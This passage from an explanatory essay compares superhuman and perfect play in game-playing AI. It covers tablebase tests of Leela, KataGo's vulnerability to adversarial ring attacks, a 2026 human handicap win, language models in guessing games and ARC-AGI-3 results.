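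*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match between DeepMind's program AlphaZero and Stockfish, then a leading chess program. AlphaZero lost no games, but its advantage was modest by the rating formula. With draws counting as half a point, its 28 wins and 72 draws gave it 64 points out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points.

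Ratings measure strength relative to other players in the same pool. If every player in the pool misplayed a certain ending, the mistake would not lower anyone's rating. Researchers need to know the right moves to find such mistakes.

### Distance from perfect play

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, distinguish superhuman play, which is better than people or strong programs can manage, from perfect play, which is choosing an optimal move in every legal position. Nobody knows what perfect play is for the whole game of chess, but for positions with up to seven pieces, programs have worked out the result of every line and stored the answers in databases called tablebases. According to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), these positions can be played perfectly by looking up the answer in a tablebase, while an ordinary chess program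 finds strong moves in any position but usually cannot guarantee that they are optimal.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. They tested positions with three or four pieces, including the kings, in which a player could throw away a win or a draw. They counted a move as a mistake only if it did so, and a slow win was as good as a quick one. The table combines their results for the six kinds of four-piece ending they tested, about 20.6 million positions:

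| Version of Leela | Rating | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 1717 | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 3062 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The chess program Leela can either play the move its neural network rates highest or first search by running 400 simulations of how the game might continue. With search, the strong version made no mistakes in three-piece endings and about 35 per million positions in four-piece ones. In one position with a king and pawn against a king and rook, two king moves win, but Leela gave a higher rating to a third move that only draws. It needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move.

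This is nearly perfect, but these are some of the simplest positions in chess. Leela probably makes more mistakes in the middle of a game, where they can't be counted with a tablebase.

Programs with equal ratings can also have different weaknesses. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) used the same nominal rating of 2850 for both programs and tested their networks without search. In winning positions with a rook against a pawn, Stockfish made mistakes 3.6% of the time and Leela 1.2%. With a queen and a rook against a pawn, Stockfish's rate was 0.3% and Leela's was 1.1%.

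The gap between strong and perfect play is larger in some Go endings. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgames that an exact solver can solve. Starting from winning positions against the solver, KataGo won 90.8% of one set of games. On 22 difficult puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go, it chose a winning move 73.6% of the time after a short search. Searching longer raised this rate at first and then lowered it.

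Husna and Müller also compared two of KataGo's networks, which had ratings of 13,489 and 7,098 based on games between versions of KataGo. Taken literally, the formula predicts that the weaker network would win about one game in 10¹⁶. On 126 of the endgame positions, the weaker network found a correct move 84.0% of the time with a short search, compared with 98.3% for the stronger one. A large difference in ratings can therefore come from a much smaller difference in how often players choose correctly, because a game contains many moves and a single mistake can lose it.

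These studies don't include people, who might do much worse on the same positions. They show only that a program can be far stronger than its opponents without always choosing the best action.

### Learning without human games

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and no examples of how people play it. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these numbers to look ahead, mostly along promising moves, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network to better match the moves the search favored and the results of the games. The improved network makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

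Self-play avoids the limit that copying people can impose, such as the rating of about 1500 at which the small chess models trained on human games stopped improving. But the program learns only from positions that its own games reach, and its only opponent has the same blind spots.

Kong and his colleagues tested how close this method comes to perfect play in two games with exact solutions, Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. On a 10-by-11 board, the standard agents chose a correct move only 47.4% of the time when one existed, and they made at least one mistake in each of their 60 games. They usually played correctly only near the end, when few squares were left.

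In the games that Kong and colleagues examined, the agents made no mistakes on square boards. This may be because square boards have a simple solution. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other.

Kong and his colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. On the 10 by 11 board, the new agents made no mistakes in 60 games against themselves. From positions reached by random moves, however, they chose correctly in only 29 of 35 cases. Training had removed their mistakes from the positions they normally reached, but left some in other positions, where mistakes rarely lost them games.

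The results for Connect Four are harder to interpret because the solver gives higher scores to faster wins. The standard agents matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, but some of their mistakes may only have delayed a win. Kong and his colleagues also didn't test their agents against people. The study shows that self-play doesn't necessarily lead to perfect play, but it doesn't show how often the strongest programs make such mistakes.

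### One position, two evaluations

Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks on Leela's evaluations of chess positions, as they did on the forecasts discussed earlier. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. Some changes to a position should leave the rating the same. For example, only pawn moves and castling depend on the board's orientation, so rotating a position with no pawns or castling rights doesn't affect who is winning.

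| Change to the position | Ratings that differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings that differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

Leela is thus both superhuman and incoherent, though large contradictions are rare. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

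Some of these changes have a reasonable explanation. After a move, Leela's search starts one step later and can reach further ahead, so the new rating may be better informed, just as a person may change her mind after thinking longer about a decision. This doesn't justify different ratings for a rotated board, because rotation changes only how the position looks.

Leela was much more consistent when Fluri and his colleagues swapped the two sides in positions from real games than when they rotated random boards without pawns. Such boards are rare in master games, so Leela, like the Chomp agents, may be less reliable in positions it has seldom met. A program that is very consistent in ordinary tests could therefore contradict itself more often in unfamiliar situations, and an opponent could look for those situations. When Fluri and his colleagues used a program to search for them, it found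 up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling did.

### A strategy that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Their program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The program won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million steps of search per move.

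The program, which Wang and colleagues call an adversary, doesn't play Go well. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds it. KataGo evidently treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses the whole group. Human experts learned to do this without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the method also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and others.

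Most amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. No set of ratings can describe these results. If the adversary wins 97% of its games against KataGo, the Elo formula puts it about 600 points above KataGo, which should itself be far above any amateur, so the ratings would wrongly predict that the adversary beats amateurs.

This is a cycle in who beats whom, not in anyone's preferences. KataGo loses because it misjudges the ring. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences and probabilities could hold the same false belief and lose the same way. Discussing money pumps, Bales similarly argued that people who exploit others usually rely on something other than incoherence.

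KataGo also faced a harder test than human champions do, because nobody can practice endlessly against a frozen copy of a grandmaster and see how she would respond to every position. A person who fell for the trick would probably learn from it, while the frozen copy of KataGo couldn't. But these differences don't explain why human experts could use the trick themselves, or why KataGo fell for it in the first place. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily tell a beginner how to defend against it.

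Tseng and his colleagues tested three defenses, and each time they trained new adversaries to attack the defended program:

| Defense | Results of the new attacks |
|---|---|
| Add examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training | An adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 steps of search per move |
| Alternate nine times between training an attacker and training a defender | One adversary won 81% of games when the defender used 512 steps of search; another won 42% at 65,536 |
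| Replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design | The new program was still vulnerable to ring attacks |

The first two defenses worked against the attacks they were trained on, and the first stopped the original adversary from winning at all. But small changes to the ring or the stones inside it made the attack work again, even though people could handle all the variations about equally well. KataGo seems to have learned particular shapes rather than the general idea. One adversary also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

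Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays itself may never face an opponent who exploits its error about rings. The defenses did help somewhat, as attacks on the defended versions won less often when KataGo searched more. These results are evidence that strong average play doesn't guarantee resistance to a determined opponent, and a company that let an agent negotiate with strangers would need both.

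### A human victory in 2026

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts that advantage at roughly 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months. Before the match, he said that beating an AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

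The time limits also favored Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Even so, it could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, and Tseng and his colleagues estimate that a 2023 version of KataGo was already superhuman with 64 steps of search.

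The match shows that the gap between KataGo and the best person is smaller than some analysts thought when they suggested that even a six-stone handicap might be necessary. Three games are too few to show how much smaller, and Shin said afterward that he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with a two-stone handicap. People have also become stronger by training with Go programs, which raises the level a program must reach to count as superhuman.

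According to the news reports, Shin played for territory and avoided most fights rather than using the ring trick, so his victory is no evidence about whether KataGo still has that weakness.

Shin saw a different weakness in KataGo, which doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. "AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect," he said. This is one player's impression, but KataGo's training could explain it. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it estimates its chances against an opponent who rarely makes mistakes. Such an opponent will almost always win with a two-stone advantage. A human teacher who gives a beginner a handicap would choose complicated moves that beginners tend to answer badly, even if a perfect opponent could punish them.

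In a position that is lost against a perfect opponent, every move leads to a loss, so none counts as a mistake and perfect play is no guide to choosing among them. To choose well, a player has to know what mistakes the actual opponent is likely to make.

### When the best move depends on other people's mistakes

Economists study this problem with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes. He compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces, and the prize goes to whoever best matches the average choice.

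If the target is half the average and everyone picks at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 25. If everyone realizes this and picks 25, the best guess is 12.5. Repeating this reasoning gives 6.25, then about 3.1, and so on toward 0. The process stops at 0, because if everyone else picks 0, nobody can do better by picking something else. Economists call this situation a Nash equilibrium.

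Most people stop well before 0. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, describes a study by Iuliia Alekseenko and three colleagues, who gave five language models versions of the game that earlier researchers had tested on people. Each model answered 50 times in each of 16 scenarios. The last column of the table shows the target if the average guess is the same as the human average:

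| Target | People's average guess | Models' average guesses | Target at the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | About 27 | 2.00 for Llama 4 Maverick, 12.72 for Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.5 |
| Two-thirds of the average | 36.73 | 2.80 to 22.24 | 24.5 |

The models played closer to the equilibrium than people did. Larger versions of Llama came closer to it than smaller ones, whose guesses were often as high as people's or higher. But the models' guesses were often too low to win against these people. In the two-thirds game, all five average guesses were below 24.5.

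This is what one would expect if the models overestimated how rational people are. But the game is famous, so the models may also have repeated the textbook answer, or they may have assumed that they were playing against other models. They did pick higher numbers when the target depended on the highest guess instead of the average, and when the researchers told them to act as someone angry or someone who reasons less carefully.

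Suppose four people guess 10, 20, 33 and 45, and a fifth player joins them. If the fifth player picks 0, the average of all five guesses is 21.6 and the target is half that, 10.8, so the person who picked 10 wins. If the fifth player picks 12, the average is 24 and the target is 12, so the fifth player wins. Any whole number from 11 to 14 would win, and anything below 10 would lose. An agent that always guessed 2 would therefore lose to these people, while one that always guessed 13 would beat them.

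The equilibrium guess of 0 sometimes beats people who don't reason all the way to it. If all four people had picked 27, a guess of 0 would have won because it is closer than 27 to the target of 10.8. It loses when at least one person reasons far enough to land near the target but stops before 0. Whether the theoretically rational move wins therefore depends on both the average of people's guesses and how much they vary.

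With only two players, a player who picks 0 either wins or ties, whatever the opponent guesses. If the guesses are *a* and *b*, two-thirds of their average is (*a* + *b*)/3, which is below the midpoint between them, (*a* + *b*)/2, so the lower guess is always closer. The models picked low numbers in this version, but Alekseenko and her colleagues read their explanations and found none that made this argument correctly. Dolan quotes the researchers as saying that their results show differences between models and people, not that the models are superior.

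Chess and Go also have two players, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, perfect play guarantees at least the best result a player can force from the start, whatever the opponent does. But it may gain much less than a strategy that exploits a particular opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. Always playing paper would beat that opponent every round, but would start losing if the opponent noticed and switched to scissors.

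With many players, the equilibrium guess of 0 is the best choice only if the others also guess 0 or come very close. The best guess therefore depends on whether the opponents are people or machines, both for artificial agents and for people. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes an experiment in which people played guessing games for money, with a prize of £3 in one version. As the title indicates, people expected language models to be rational and cooperative. If an opponent is likely to guess close to 0, it makes sense to guess lower than against a person.

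To test whether models can beat people at this game, researchers need to score them on winning, not on how close their guesses come to 0. *BehaviorBench* (2026) includes such a test, using records of people's guesses over repeated rounds. The distinction also matters outside games. An agent setting a price or bidding at an auction could reason flawlessly about perfectly rational rivals and still lose money because its actual rivals are people who make mistakes.

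### Known games and unfamiliar ones

A program that beats everyone at a game may be unable to do anything else. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence. A system's skill depends on the knowledge its designers built in, how much it has practiced, and how well it learns. Designers who know the task in advance can supply as much knowledge and practice as the system needs, so a high score is weak evidence that it learns well. If two students get the same exam result, but one studied for ten hours and the other for a thousand, the first learned faster. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much it practiced.

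AlphaZero needed no human games, but it still needed a vast amount of practice. Wang and his colleagues estimate that training the KataGo network they attacked would have taken one V100, a type of graphics chip, over 15,000 days. That is about 41 years, which is longer than Shin had lived when he beat it with a handicap at age 26.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter where skill comes from. A trading program that makes money pursues its goal effectively, whether it learned in a day or in 41 years. But the source of its skill matters for predicting how it will do in a market it has never seen.

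Unfamiliar games can separate learning from practice. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with people. In the foundation's tests, people could solve every game, while the best language model at the time scored about 0.5%.

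The foundation reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI to manage what information is available to the model during a long game. Both results came out on the same day, so the difference isn't progress over time. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

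Which score is fairer depends on whether the agent is the model alone or the whole system. A person who forgets the rules she has just worked out will play badly, but she might play very well if she could keep notes. The notes wouldn't make her learn faster, but they would let her use what she had learned. The 62.7% score is a better measure of how well the model learns under the same conditions as its rivals, while the 99.9% score is more relevant to what a company could achieve with the whole system, provided the company's work resembles these games.

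The rise from 0.5% in six months is strong evidence against the idea that language models can do well only at tasks they have practiced. But Chollet's objection can still apply in a new form, because developers who know what kind of game to expect can build thousands of similar ones for practice. The test games then become less unfamiliar, even if no model has seen them. Measuring how much of the improvement carries over would require a new kind of game.

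Even unfamiliar games have a goal that a designer chose, so a researcher couldn't tell from a model's success at them whether the model would make the same choice between $3,000 and a car if the order of the options were reversed.
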